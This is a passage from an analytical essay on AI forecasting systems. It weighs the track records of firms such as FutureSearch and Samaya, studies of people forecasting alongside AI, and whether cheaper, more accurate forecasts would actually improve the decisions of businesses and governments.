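FutureSearch published the ranking in advance, so it couldn't pick the winners afterwards. But ten months is only one short test. If such a portfolio typically swings by 20% a year, someone with no skill would gain 25% or more over ten months about one time in 12. A firm that tried several methods would be even more likely to find one that looked good.

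The portfolio could also have been an unintended bet on one kind of company. If the highly ranked shares were mostly technology firms and the low-ranked ones mostly banks, a good year for technology would look like forecasting skill. A fair test would compare the portfolio with others that had the same mix of industries and company sizes. It would also subtract trading costs and the fees for borrowing the shares to bet against, which can be high for unpopular companies.

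Schwarz also points out that even if the ranking succeeded through skill, it shows only that FutureSearch's method was good ten months earlier. The firm has changed its system since then, so a customer today would be buying a different product from the one with the track record, though probably a better one.

### Samaya's earnings estimates

Samaya, an AI company that works for banks and hedge funds, took a much clearer test in autumn 2026. It had told Fortune magazine that it could predict companies' quarterly results better than Wall Street analysts, and Roberts asked it to prove this on 50 companies (Roberts, 2026, *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*).

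Fortune and Samaya chose the companies together, from ten industries, among those due to report between 26 October and 5 November. For each one, Samaya predicted either revenue or earnings per share at least a day before the announcement. Roberts compared its figures with the analysts' consensus from Bloomberg, and Samaya was closer 40 times. These are the results that he gives in full:

| Company and measure | Samaya | Analysts | Actual |
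|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, revenue | $34.52 billion | $34.77 billion | $34.31 billion |
| UPS, adjusted earnings per share | $1.65 | $1.62 | $1.67 |
| Palantir, revenue | $2.30 billion | $2.18 billion | $2.31 billion |
| Permian Resources, earnings per share | $0.69 | $0.625 | $0.69 |
| Yum Brands, earnings per share | $1.42 | $1.49 | $1.56 |

If Samaya and the analysts were equally likely to be closer each time, Samaya would win at least 40 times out of 50 in only about one in 84,000 sets of 50 comparisons. Selective reporting is less of a worry than with the trading claims, because Samaya committed to its predictions in advance and Roberts counted all of them. Samaya approached Fortune, and probably wouldn't have without good results in its own tests, but that doesn't invalidate the 40 wins.

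The comparison with the analysts is the weak point, because companies usually report earnings slightly above the consensus, partly because managers encourage analysts to set targets that the company can beat. In four of the five cases in the table, the actual figure was higher than the analysts expected. If three quarters of the 50 companies beat the consensus, someone who knew nothing about the companies would have won about 37 times by adding a cent or so to every estimate, and 40 wins would be only a little better.

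Samaya does seem to have done more than that. It correctly estimated below the consensus for Verizon, and its estimate for Palantir was off by $10 million, while the analysts' was off by $130 million. Roberts says most of its wins were by a considerable margin. One could settle the matter by raising each consensus estimate by the amount the company usually beats it, then counting how often Samaya still wins.

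Samaya may also have benefited from newer information. A consensus is an average of many analysts' estimates, some of which may be weeks old. Samaya could use anything public up to the day before, including results from similar companies that had already reported. An investor who reads only the most recent estimates might be harder to beat than the consensus.

Roberts doesn't report whether anyone could have made money from the predictions. He explains that investors push a company's share price up when it beats the consensus and down when it misses. But many investors know that companies tend to beat the consensus, and the price may already reflect that. To profit, a trader would need to know something the price doesn't already reflect, and be right often enough to cover the cost of trading.

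Samaya's chief executive, Maithra Raghu, told Roberts that the analysts mostly beat Samaya on very big companies, such as Amazon and Google, which attract a lot of private research that Samaya doesn't have. Shares in these companies are also among the easiest to trade in large amounts, so Samaya's advantage may be smallest where a big investor could use it most.

According to Alexander, Preseen's bot beat every human in Market Pulse, a Metaculus tournament on financial questions. He thinks AI may have a special advantage in finance because the field has so much data, but he calls this speculative, and the evidence for it comes from only one tournament and one earnings season.

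### AI forecasts against market prices

Buyers can look up the price on a busy prediction market for free, so an AI forecast of the same event is worth paying for only if it improves on that price. Beating the market price is a harder test than most contests, especially in liquid markets, where people can trade large amounts without moving the price much.

Eclibra says that AI models still do worse than the consensus on liquid prediction markets, but names no study. *AIA Forecaster* found the same in 2025. Its system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but was less accurate than the prices on a harder set of questions from liquid markets. Models have improved a good deal since then, so the result may be out of date. ForecastBench's market questions can't show whether models still do worse than the markets, because forecasters there see the price.

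Market prices aren't perfect, however. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compared the firm's superforecasters with Polymarket on the decisions of 25 central-bank meetings. The superforecasters scored 0.102 on average and Polymarket 0.126, where lower is better. Polymarket's score was about 24% worse, or about 18% worse under another way of averaging. Good Judgment sells the superforecasters' predictions and already knew they had a strong record with central banks, so other topics might give a different result. Still, if skilled people can beat a market price, equally skilled software could too.

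A forecast that is less accurate than the market price can still be useful when combined with it. *AIA Forecaster* found that mixing its system's forecasts with market prices was more accurate than using the prices alone. Suppose the price and the AI's forecast miss the true probability by unrelated amounts. Their average will then have a lower squared error than the price as long as the AI's squared error is less than three times the price's. In practice the errors overlap because both rely on the same news, so the AI has to be more accurate than that for the average to help.

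Most questions that a company cares about have no market price. Mantic counted about 848,000 numerical questions that resolved on Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi in 2026. After it removed duplicates, trivial questions and questions about sports, weather or cryptocurrency prices, about 3,900 remained, fewer than one in 200. An AI forecast has less competition on questions that these platforms don't cover, but the buyer also has no market price to check it against.

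## Will AI take the superforecaster's job?

AI can already put good probabilities on questions about the next few months, which is much of what made superforecasters valuable. A superforecaster at an AI firm may also write questions, set the criteria for resolving them, judge the AI's reasoning, look for its errors and explain the results to clients. There is much less evidence about how well AI can do those tasks, but none of them looks permanently safe from automation.

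### The job, task by task

Software can write questions in bulk, and Good Judgment uses AI for this, but *Curating the Future* found that many of the questions are poor. Working out what a client should ask is harder still. Schwarz says in the interview published by The Transcript Desk that even he has to make an effort to identify which decisions he is making and which outcomes he is tracking. A forecaster who knows the client's business has an advantage here.

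People may also be better at spotting vague criteria. When Alexander asked about halving the rate of colds, both AI systems gave a single number, while the human superforecaster noticed an ambiguity and gave a range. This is only one example, and a customer could ask the software to look for ambiguities first. There may also be less need for this skill, because precise criteria matter most when people bet against each other. Alexander points out that a customer can ask an AI to answer the question she meant, even if nobody could grade the answer.

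The best AI systems estimate probabilities about as well as strong groups of people. In October Harford reported that superforecasters scored 68.9 on ForecastBench and the best AI systems scored 68.8. Some forecasting techniques fit into a short prompt. Metaculus tells its own bots to note how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to "yes" and one that leads to "no". It also tells them to favour the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

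Superforecasters may still be better than AI at disagreeing with the market. According to Good Judgment, an AI system tested by the Financial Times on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions relied heavily on market prices and did no better than them, while superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the rate cut of September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, the market was in the low 90s, and the AI dipped below 90%. The superforecasters' advantage was small, since a 92% forecast of something that happens has a squared error of only 0.0064. Their 100% forecast would have had a squared error of 1 if the Fed hadn't cut. Good Judgment says an AI anchored to market prices can't resist the market's overreactions, but a developer could hide the prices from it.

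Software now does some of the judging too. *AIA Forecaster* uses a supervising agent to reconcile forecasts that disagree. According to a survey of the research, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), discussion between models improves accuracy when the models differ, but not when they are copies of the same one. A person might still notice a mistake that every copy makes. But Schwarz expects the models' explanations to eventually make little sense to human readers, while their forecasts still turn out accurate. A person who can't follow the reasoning can only check the track record, which software can also do.

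People still find mistakes in the systems' work, as the expert reviewers did in Liptay's study. De Neufville adds that agents can't read some web pages that people can, and that they sometimes misapply probability, trust their reasoning too much or miss connections. He expects the web page problem to be easy to fix and the other flaws to be harder, though they can probably be fixed too. It would be hard to build a career on finding these errors, because each one a forecaster reports helps the developers fix it.

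Good Judgment also uses AI to write reports for clients. De Neufville argues that decision-makers need to know why an event is likely and what would make it more or less likely, and that a panel of people is often too slow and expensive to tell them. Alexander thinks the public may accept a precise figure such as 11% more readily from a machine than from a person.

Harford thinks something would be lost if AI took over forecasting, because much of a forecast's value comes from making it. A good forecasting exercise makes experts and decision-makers think through the possibilities together. He cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. But a client who only reads the finished forecast misses this benefit, whether a superforecaster or a machine made it. A superforecaster could run such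 exercises for clients, which would be closer to teaching than to forecasting.

### What skilled forecasters expect

De Neufville has publicly changed his mind about whether AI can compete with human forecasters. In October 2024 his answer was "It looks like not yet". In August 2025 he wrote that the best models still couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He doubted that language models could produce new insights near the limits of human knowledge. By August 2026 language models had solved important open problems in mathematics, and he dropped that objection. He now thinks AI is close to top human performance and asks how much human supervision it still needs. His work with Preseen gives him a reason to be optimistic about the technology.

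Good Judgment has the opposite interest. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, its chief executive, Warren Hatch, argues that the excitement has run well ahead of the measured results and calls for a proper competition. On whether to use people or machines, the company answers "Superforecasters plus AI". It also quotes an unnamed superforecaster who expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard" for AI because it requires restraint and good calibration on many odd types of question.

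A few other top superforecasters told Alexander that they were no longer confident of beating the bots. Schwarz says that one of the best forecasters he has worked with expects to lose to FutureSearch's system in a tournament on familiar, near-term events. But the forecaster thinks he would have a huge edge in a world that AI had transformed, where past cases would be a poor guide. Schwarz doesn't name him, so it is unclear whether he is Liptay. Schwarz expects AI to learn the lateral thinking this would require, but admits that it is hard to test.

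According to Schwarz, human superforecasters tend to think their accuracy is already close to the best possible, so any improvement on it will be tiny. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan similarly predict, in a passage Alexander quotes, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially people working in teams with simple automated tools. If they are right, AI will never clearly beat the superforecasters. It could still take most of their work, because few customers will pay thousands of dollars for a forecast that is no better than one costing a few dollars.

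### Experiments on people forecasting with AI

Early experiments tested whether AI could help people forecast. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions and could consult an AI assistant. Some had an assistant designed to give good advice in the style of a superforecaster, while others had one designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had a less advanced model that gave no numerical predictions.

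Both assistants made people 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. When one unusual question was left out, the gain was 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the bad one. Good advice seems to have helped more, but bad advice also helped a lot. Perhaps any discussion of a question makes people think harder about it, although the experiment can't confirm that.

An AI firm deciding whether to keep a superforecaster needs to know whether a person can improve the machine's forecasts. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) tested this in a pilot study. Ming recruited adults in Berkeley by flyer and put them in teams of three, some with a language model and some without. Each person individually forecast Polymarket questions that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Afterwards, Ming grouped the people with AI by how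 they had used it.

| Group | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |
| Polymarket's price | – | 0.035 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 0.136, only slightly better than the people without it and far worse than the AI alone. Those who used the AI to check their own guesses did worse than someone who always answered 50%. Ming found that they used it to confirm what they already thought. Even the people who mostly adopted the AI's answers did worse than the weakest of the four models, which scored 0.071.

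The nine people who reasoned back and forth with the AI beat all four models, the best of which scored 0.046. They stood out more for curiosity, intellectual humility and skill at seeing other people's perspectives than for intelligence. Superforecasters probably have more of these qualities than people recruited by flyer, so they might do well with AI too.

But nine people is a very small sample, and Ming warns that the comparison between the groups can't show cause and effect. Polymarket's prices were also public. Anyone who copied them would have scored about 0.035, so the nine may have done well partly by using them.

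Ming also tried a model that asked questions and did not give answers. Thirty percent of people reasoned productively with it, compared with 21% for the ordinary models. Users rated their satisfaction with it at one or two out of ten. A firm could sell such a product as a way to keep clients thinking, but it might struggle to find buyers.

### Does a person still improve the best systems?

A human forecaster who is less accurate than an AI can still improve its forecasts when the two are combined, if they make different mistakes. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that such differences improve combinations of AI models, and the same logic applies to people.

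Suppose the person's and the machine's forecasts both miss the true probability by amounts that average out to zero. Giving the person some weight then improves the combined forecast if:

correlation of their errors < machine's typical error ÷ person's typical error

If the person's typical error is 25% larger than the machine's, adding the person's forecast helps only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.8. At 0.6, the best mix gives the person a weight of about 24% and reduces the squared error by about 6% compared with the machine alone. At 0.9, the firm should ignore the person's forecast.

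A superforecaster who uses AI for research risks losing this advantage. De Neufville says that top forecasters already do so, and their errors will probably become more like the AI's. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites an earlier study in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but could make the crowd less accurate.

Direct evidence on whether combining human and machine forecasts helps is mixed. The gain from combining *AIA Forecaster*'s forecasts with market prices suggests that in 2025 the human crowd and the machine could still improve each other's forecasts. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found no such benefit in a tournament on the prospects of new ventures. Combining the best human's forecasts with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not improve on the model alone, and neither did any other pairing of a person with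 a model. The researchers combined forecasts that people and models had made separately, so people working with the model might have done better.

Metaculus's results from spring 2026 allow a rough estimate for very strong forecasters. Under Metaculus's logarithmic score, averaging two teams' probabilities gives a better result than the average of their two scores. The gain is at most:

100 × (gap between the teams' scores ÷ 100)² ÷ 8

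The square is averaged over all questions. With a typical gap of about 18 points, the gain is at most about 0.4 points per question. The Pros were 1.25 points ahead of the bots, so an equal mix would gain another 0.6 points over the bots alone.

Adding ten Pros to the ten best bots would have improved the bots' score by about one point per question, roughly equivalent to raising the chance given to the right outcome from 70% to 70.7%. Most of that gain depends on the Pros' lead, which could be luck. The gain might be worth paying for before a billion-dollar decision, but not for a weekly forecast about a supplier.

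People may add more on unusual questions, as Hatch argues. But in a large field experiment on retail sales, also cited in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, fully automated forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the horizon short. Shops have plenty of sales data, though, so the result may not carry over to a war or a coup.

### Earlier guesses about when AI would catch up

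Nate Silver, known for forecasting elections, gave one of the longest estimates. The Center for AI Safety quoted it in September 2024 when announcing FiveThirtyNine, and Bastani and colleagues contrasted a later version with the economist Tyler Cowen's view.

| Reported | Who | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Silver | 15 or 20 years to superhuman forecasting |
| October 2025 | Silver | 10–15 years to match top forecasters |
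| October 2025 | Cowen | 1–2 years to match them |
| October 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute's trend line | Parity on ForecastBench in November 2026 |
| February 2026 | Median superforecaster | AI beats the ForecastBench baseline by 2028 |

Cowen's prediction was the most accurate. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters, far sooner than Silver expected. Silver's 2024 estimate was for superhuman forecasting, a higher standard that the tests don't yet show AI has met, but his timeline now looks much too slow.

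The Center for AI Safety responded to Silver by prematurely declaring its own bot superhuman. Anyone who believed this in 2024 and dismissed human forecasters would have been wrong for at least two years.

### Superforecasters' record on AI

Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress in general. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic.

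Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year, and it did so in April.

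These misses are related, because revenue, mathematics and software skill all depend on how fast AI improves. Someone who underestimates that speed will be wrong about all three. Todd may therefore have found one large mistake rather than several, though the speed of AI improvement is also what matters most here.

Superforecasters don't seem to have had special insight into such subjects before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts that 169 superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022, on topics including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

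Skilled forecasters have also underestimated the bots they compete against. When the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup opened, participants expected the best bot to score 40% of the top humans' average, but Mantic scored over 80%. A year later, Metaculus users thought a bot was unlikely to win.

The superforecasters expected AI to beat them on ForecastBench sooner than experts or the public did, so self-interest doesn't seem to explain their caution. Their date of 2028 may still prove too late, given how close the scores were by October. It makes sense to shift their timelines for AI's abilities earlier.

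Bringing forward their estimates of job losses by the same amount makes less sense. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Software can become good at a job long before employers reorganise the work around it. Liptay reportedly expects AI to take his job, which would require both good enough software and employers who reorganise around it.

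### Less demand, different work or the end of the occupation

Demand for probabilities from human forecasters on ordinary short-range questions will probably fall, as it already has at FutureSearch. Some of the remaining demand comes from Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, which need skilled people to compare AI with. If bots become much better forecasters than people, both organizations will have less reason to pay for that comparison.

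The work is changing, but the new tasks may not require many people. Suppose a firm makes 100,000 forecasts, as Mantic did for its company scenarios, and has superforecasters check one in every hundred. At an hour per check, that would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work for one person. The firm would need more people if it checked the most important forecasts in depth, and fewer if other AI systems did the first round of checks.

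Customers making high-stakes decisions may insist on human involvement for longer. Good Judgment always involves people in its client work. At a conference session described by Harvard Kennedy School, the security expert Juliette Kayyem said she wanted "meaningful human judgment and human responsibility" before anyone acts on a consequential decision. But an official can take that responsibility without employing a superforecaster.

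The evidence that AI will end the occupation is much weaker. AI would also have to choose useful questions, catch its own mistakes and satisfy clients who now pay for human judgement. The forecasting contests don't test any of these abilities. FutureSearch could provide some of this evidence by publishing how often Liptay changes the AI's probabilities and whether his changes make them more accurate.

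## Will today's decision-making look like "Stone Age thinking"?

Accurate forecasts are not enough for Schwarz's prediction to come true. Someone also has to ask a useful question, get an answer that would change her decision, and act on it. AI forecasters now match strong groups of people on short-range questions, but there is much less evidence on the other steps. Companies and intelligence agencies have had accurate forecasting tools before and mostly ignored them.

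### The case for the prediction

If every decision contains a forecast, as Schwarz argues, better forecasts could improve almost any decision. In the interview published by The Transcript Desk, he says that until recently, anyone who wanted a forecast had to hire a forecaster for a couple of days, or post a question on a prediction market and wait for a few hundred people to study it. An AI forecast takes minutes and costs a few dollars. A family could get one before moving house, and a government could get hundreds before signing a treaty.

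Schwarz writes in Asterisk that he learned about COVID-19 from Metaculus in February 2020 and so cancelled a trip that would have left him stranded.

FutureSearch already adjusts each new forecast based on earlier ones, and it wants to link them all into one consistent picture of the world. Suppose its system gives one customer a 40% chance that a shipping strait will close, a 35% chance of a recession if it does and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of a recession must then be 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.20, or 26%. If the system has given another customer a 35% chance of a recession overall, at least one of these numbers is wrong, and finding the mistake improves the forecasts for both customers. An exporter, a bank and a finance ministry could then plan from the same set of numbers.

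He thinks the stakes are very high, and expects people to look back on this century's decisions about AI as they now look back on decisions about communism, the Second World War and the atom bomb. He thinks accurate forecasts don't yet inform those decisions, but that within a couple of years everyone might have an adviser as smart as Henry Kissinger that is "actually trying to help".

The prediction could come true even if AI never gets much better at forecasting. Harford explains that on ForecastBench's index, a perfect forecaster would score 100 and someone who always answered 50% would score 50. Superforecasters and the best AI systems score about 69, and ordinary people about 63, so even the best forecasters are closer to guesswork than to perfection. But hardly anyone uses forecasts even that good today, and people who do could later make us look ignorant. In the same way, sailors in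 1800 seem badly informed about the weather to us, even though we still can't predict whether it will rain in three weeks.

### When a better probability changes a choice

As with the manufacturer's steel, a better forecast saves money only if it moves the estimated probability across the break-even point. Suppose flood protection costs a business $20,000 and would prevent a $100,000 loss, so it is worth buying if the chance of a flood is above 20%. If the owner thinks the chance is 15%, a better forecast of 18% doesn't change the decision, but with a better forecast of 30%, buying protection saves an expected $10,000 after its cost.

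But she has to decide whether to pay for a forecast before she knows what it will be. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) measures the value of information by how much it improves the decision. Suppose research would move the owner's 15% down to 5% half the time and up to 25% the other half. At 5% she would do nothing, as before. At 25% she would buy protection and gain $5,000 on average. The forecast is worth $2,500 to her in advance, so she should pay $8 for it, but not the $20,000 that a team of superforecasters might charge. Even a perfect forecast would be worth only $12,000, because it would reduce her average cost from $15,000 to $3,000.

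Low prices are the strongest point in Schwarz's favour, because they make it sensible to buy forecasts that almost never matter. If one forecast in 1,000 saved $10,000, the average saving would be $10, which is more than the $8 each forecast cost. But somebody still has to read them, and if a manager who earns $60 an hour spent ten minutes on each, her time would cost another $10 and the firm would lose money.

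Schwarz accepts that many accurate probabilities are useless for decisions. He doubts that anyone would act differently if the Democrats had a 45% chance of winning the Senate instead of 41%. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports a stronger claim from a US national security official, who said that most high-stakes foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%.

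Whether she is right depends on where the break-even points are. A government might evacuate an embassy if the chance of an attack were above 2%, and launch a pre-emptive strike only if it were above 90%. A change from 20% to 40% would affect neither choice, but it would turn the business owner's close decision into an easy one.

Small errors near the break-even point also cost little. If the chance of a flood is really 22% and the forecast is 18%, the owner wrongly goes without protection, but this costs her only $2,000 on average. Better forecasts therefore help most where people are badly wrong. For today's decisions to look primitive, people would have to be badly wrong often, and neither Schwarz nor Alexander estimates how often they are.

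### Forecasting what an action would cause

The business owner can't affect whether it floods, but a president deciding on a tariff needs to know what the tariff would do. That requires a conditional forecast, which is the probability of one event if another happens. Conditional forecasts come first on Alexander's November list of what AI forecasters still have to prove.

About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and wouldn't guess whether they were better than the average smart person. The Institute is working on a new test, with results due in a few months.

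Even a correct conditional forecast can lead to a bad decision, as with the shop that cuts prices when business is slow. Alexander's example is whether a Democratic win in 2026 would hurt the economy in 2027. Suppose the economy has an even chance of being bad in 2026. Voters blame the Republican president for a bad economy, so the Democrats have a 75% chance of winning if it is bad and 25% if it is good. Suppose also that the winner has no effect on the economy.

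| Economy in 2026 | Chance of a bad economy in 2027 if Democrats win | Chance if Republicans win |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 60% | 60% |
| Good | 20% | 20% |
| Unknown | 50% | 30% |

The bottom row is the answer to the ordinary conditional question. It makes the Democrats look harmful because they win mostly when the economy is already bad, and a bad economy tends to last. The difference disappears once you take the state of the economy in 2026 into account.

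A forecaster can get closer to cause and effect by adding more such variables, such as whether the country is at war. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person to forecast. At Schwarz's price of a dollar or two per forecast, software could cover them all for about $1,000 to $2,000, which is cheap for a finance ministry but expensive for a family. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out a variable that matters. Alexander says at least one company already tries something like this, but he knows of no studies of how well it works.

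Nobody can score most conditional forecasts, because their conditions never occur. For decisions that come up often, a company can work around this by choosing at random. For example, a shop could toss a coin each week to decide whether to offer a discount. No president will choose at random whether to go to war.

The Forecasting Research Institute's solution is Freeciv, a free computer strategy game modelled on Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, as many times as they like. They can then compare the decision's effects with the AI's forecast. A game is much simpler than the world, so a good score wouldn't prove that the AI can predict the effects of a tariff. Alexander hopes the test will at least show how much worse AI systems are at causal questions than at ordinary ones.

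His list also includes forecasts of AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems by the end of the year. These are a set of famous open problems in mathematics, and AI has since solved one. One miss at 5% could be bad luck, but it fits the pattern of underestimates that Todd found. This is a serious problem for Schwarz's argument, because the decisions he worries about most are about AI.

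### Choosing the question and the goal

People need to know what to ask before they can use a forecast. Schwarz told Collier, in *Behind the scenes*, that writing good questions is a major bottleneck for forecasting sites, researchers and AI developers. He thinks most questions fail because they are so trivial that there is little more to learn after half an hour of research. On a good question, forecasters keep changing their minds as they learn more. Mantic announced a question-writing tournament in which questions are judged partly by whether good forecasters disagree about the answer.

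A question can divide forecasters and still be useless to a company. Yagudin and colleagues set a stricter standard for prediction markets among a company's own staff. The question must concern something the staff know about and the managers are unsure how to handle, and it must have a clear way to be resolved. Few questions pass all three tests. With AI, knowledgeable staff no longer need to bet, but the question still has to bear on a decision.

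Schwarz answers that chatbots can help with this too. A business owner worried about tariffs can describe her business to Claude, ask follow-up questions and discuss what to do, which she can't do with a market price. He bets that most people would prefer Claude's answer even if it were less accurate. That may be true, and it is a reason to expect people to use AI advice, but using it won't necessarily improve their decisions.

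People also can't learn from a forecast what they should want. Schwarz says users get stuck on whether they are aiming for money, user numbers or engagement, and on how they would measure whether a relationship had improved. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a system of government called futarchy, which would separate choosing goals from predicting which policies will achieve them. Officials would choose a measure of welfare, such as national income. Prediction markets would then estimate that measure under each proposed policy, and the government would adopt the policy with the highest estimate. But people who disagree about a policy often disagree about the measure as well.

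Alexander makes a more modest proposal in his July essay. He argues that an AI shouldn't tell people how to vote, but could describe what the country might look like under each candidate. This is sensible, but every description leaves something out, and an AI that forecasts incomes but not pollution will make some candidates look better than others.

Alexander has faced the problem of goals himself. His movement had committed its money and energy to the US–China treaty on slowing AI. FutureSearch's system gave the treaty a 1% chance, and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. The campaign could still be worthwhile at these odds. For example, raising the chance from 0.5% to 1% would justify the campaign for anyone who values the treaty at more than 200 times the campaign's cost. The forecasts don't measure that value or how much of the 1% is due to the campaign.

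Harford worries that people lose something when they stop making forecasts themselves. He compares it to having a language model write your essay. The essay may be excellent, but you miss the thinking that goes into drafting it. That loss matters for decision-making because experts and officials can work out their questions and goals while they forecast together. Schwarz largely agrees about the benefits, and says that writing down forecasts and studying your mistakes makes you humbler and more open-minded. He hopes that talking to a chatbot that is honest about its uncertainty, and asks you about yours, could have a similar effect.

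### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of a bank's collapse can help cause the event it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of collapsing if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a trusted public forecast adds 0.8 points to that chance by scaring depositors. If a forecaster publishes 2%, the chance rises to 3.6%, so her forecast is too low. The only accurate forecast is 10%, because 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 10%, but publishing it makes a collapse five times as likely as publishing nothing.

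A warning can also help prevent the event. Suppose a measles outbreak has a 60% chance without a forecast, and each percentage point in the published forecast lowers that chance by half a point because more parents vaccinate their children. The accurate forecast is then 40%, and publishing it cuts the risk by a third. Calibration doesn't distinguish this helpful forecast from the harmful one about the bank.

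Few people act on contest forecasts, so the problem rarely arises with them. It would become much more common if everyone consulted the same systems before every large decision, as Schwarz hopes. A forecaster could reduce the danger by giving the bank forecast only to a regulator, who can act on it without starting a panic. But then a few people would have information that everyone else lacks.

Harford worries about who would control these systems. He says forecasts are often attempts to shape the future, and he is uneasy about the world's most powerful companies making highly accurate ones. He quotes Carissa Véliz, author of a book on prediction and power, as saying the only way to be sure where someone will be tomorrow "is to make them be there".

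*The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (Véliz, 2026) argues that most predictions contain "veiled orders". If an executive persuades you that his product is inevitable, you buy it, which helps make his prediction come true. Véliz advises people to ask who is making a prediction, what evidence they have and who would benefit if others believed it. She also objects to letting technology companies choose the questions, and thinks people should ask what the goal of the AI race is before asking who will win it.

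She criticizes technology executives, and part of her criticism doesn't apply to forecasting firms. She complains about made-up numbers, whereas ForecastBench and Metaculus publish scores. A firm that skewed its forecasts to please a client or sell a product would lose accuracy on the questions that resolve. But it could skew conditional and very long-range forecasts, which often matter most for policy, without anyone noticing.

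Véliz's questions also apply to the "Stone Age" remark. Schwarz sells forecasts, and people who believe him are more likely to buy them. He may still be right, but this is a reason to look for evidence from people with nothing to sell. Véliz also points out that predictions can fulfil themselves only if people believe them and act on them. Smart glasses have failed in the market before, and AI forecasts could too.

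### Many decisions, few models

If a thousand companies each had a different adviser who was wrong 10% of the time, about 100 of the advisers would be wrong on any given question. If all the companies used the same AI model with the same error rate, there would be a 10% chance that all of them would be wrong at once. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but an economy can survive 100 bad investments much more easily than a thousand at once.

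Linking the forecasts doesn't solve this, as Schwarz found when his linked forecasts about Claude Fable shared a false assumption. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, once worked at a consulting firm that had modelled risk for the mortgage company Fannie Mae. He remembers spreadsheets of linked forecasts that turned out to be totally wrong, and says that an assumption such as "house prices never fall nationwide" can go unnoticed in such a model. People made that mistake without AI, so shared errors aren't new, but relying on a few AI models could make them larger.

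Schwarz replies that linked forecasts failed in the past because there were too many for economists to manage, and that AI makes the task feasible. He is nearly certain that AI will eventually make linked forecasts work, but isn't sure it can now.

Alexander would use prediction markets as a check. If two people's AIs disagree about whether a president will do well, the AIs could bet against each other, and people could trust the one that wins money over many bets. Schwarz usually tells people who propose AI-only markets that such markets are an inefficient way to get a good forecast, since people need a financial incentive to do research and AI doesn't. But Alexander wants the markets as a neutral way to compare AI systems that may be biased, which is useful even if the systems need no incentive. The bigger weakness is that if all the systems share a false assumption, none of them will bet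 against it.

### Would institutions listen?

Schwarz has been wrong about this before. Five or ten years ago, he strongly predicted that popular, heavily traded prediction markets would make humanity wiser and improve government decisions. Polymarket and Kalshi now provide such markets, but he sees no improvement. He also says that Metaculus has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years "with minimal institutional impact".

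In 2021 Kalshi launched weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, the kind of market that experts had asked for. They attracted only about $8,000 in trading each, and some forecasts were badly wrong. A week before the Omicron variant hit, traders gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed a level they then passed. Schwarz found no hospital system or public health agency that had adopted the forecasts. These markets were probably too small to deserve attention.

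Companies ignored better forecasts than these. In a report for Upstart, a lending company interested in forecasting methods, Yagudin and colleagues list more than two dozen large organisations that had tried prediction markets, including Google, Ford, Microsoft and Siemens. They found that most of these organisations had used the markets only briefly.

Accuracy doesn't seem to have been the problem. At Siemens, traders predicted that a software project would definitely miss its deadline when the usual planning tools suggested it could be on time. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) studied markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries. A later version, which Yagudin's team quotes, found that the markets' squared error was up to 25% lower than the experts' at those firms.

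Some of the markets depended on a few enthusiasts. Google's first one wound down because its founders left and nobody really knew what to do with it, according to *Mantic Monday*, a column on Astral Codex Ten. Hewlett-Packard's seems to have ended when its academic collaboration did.

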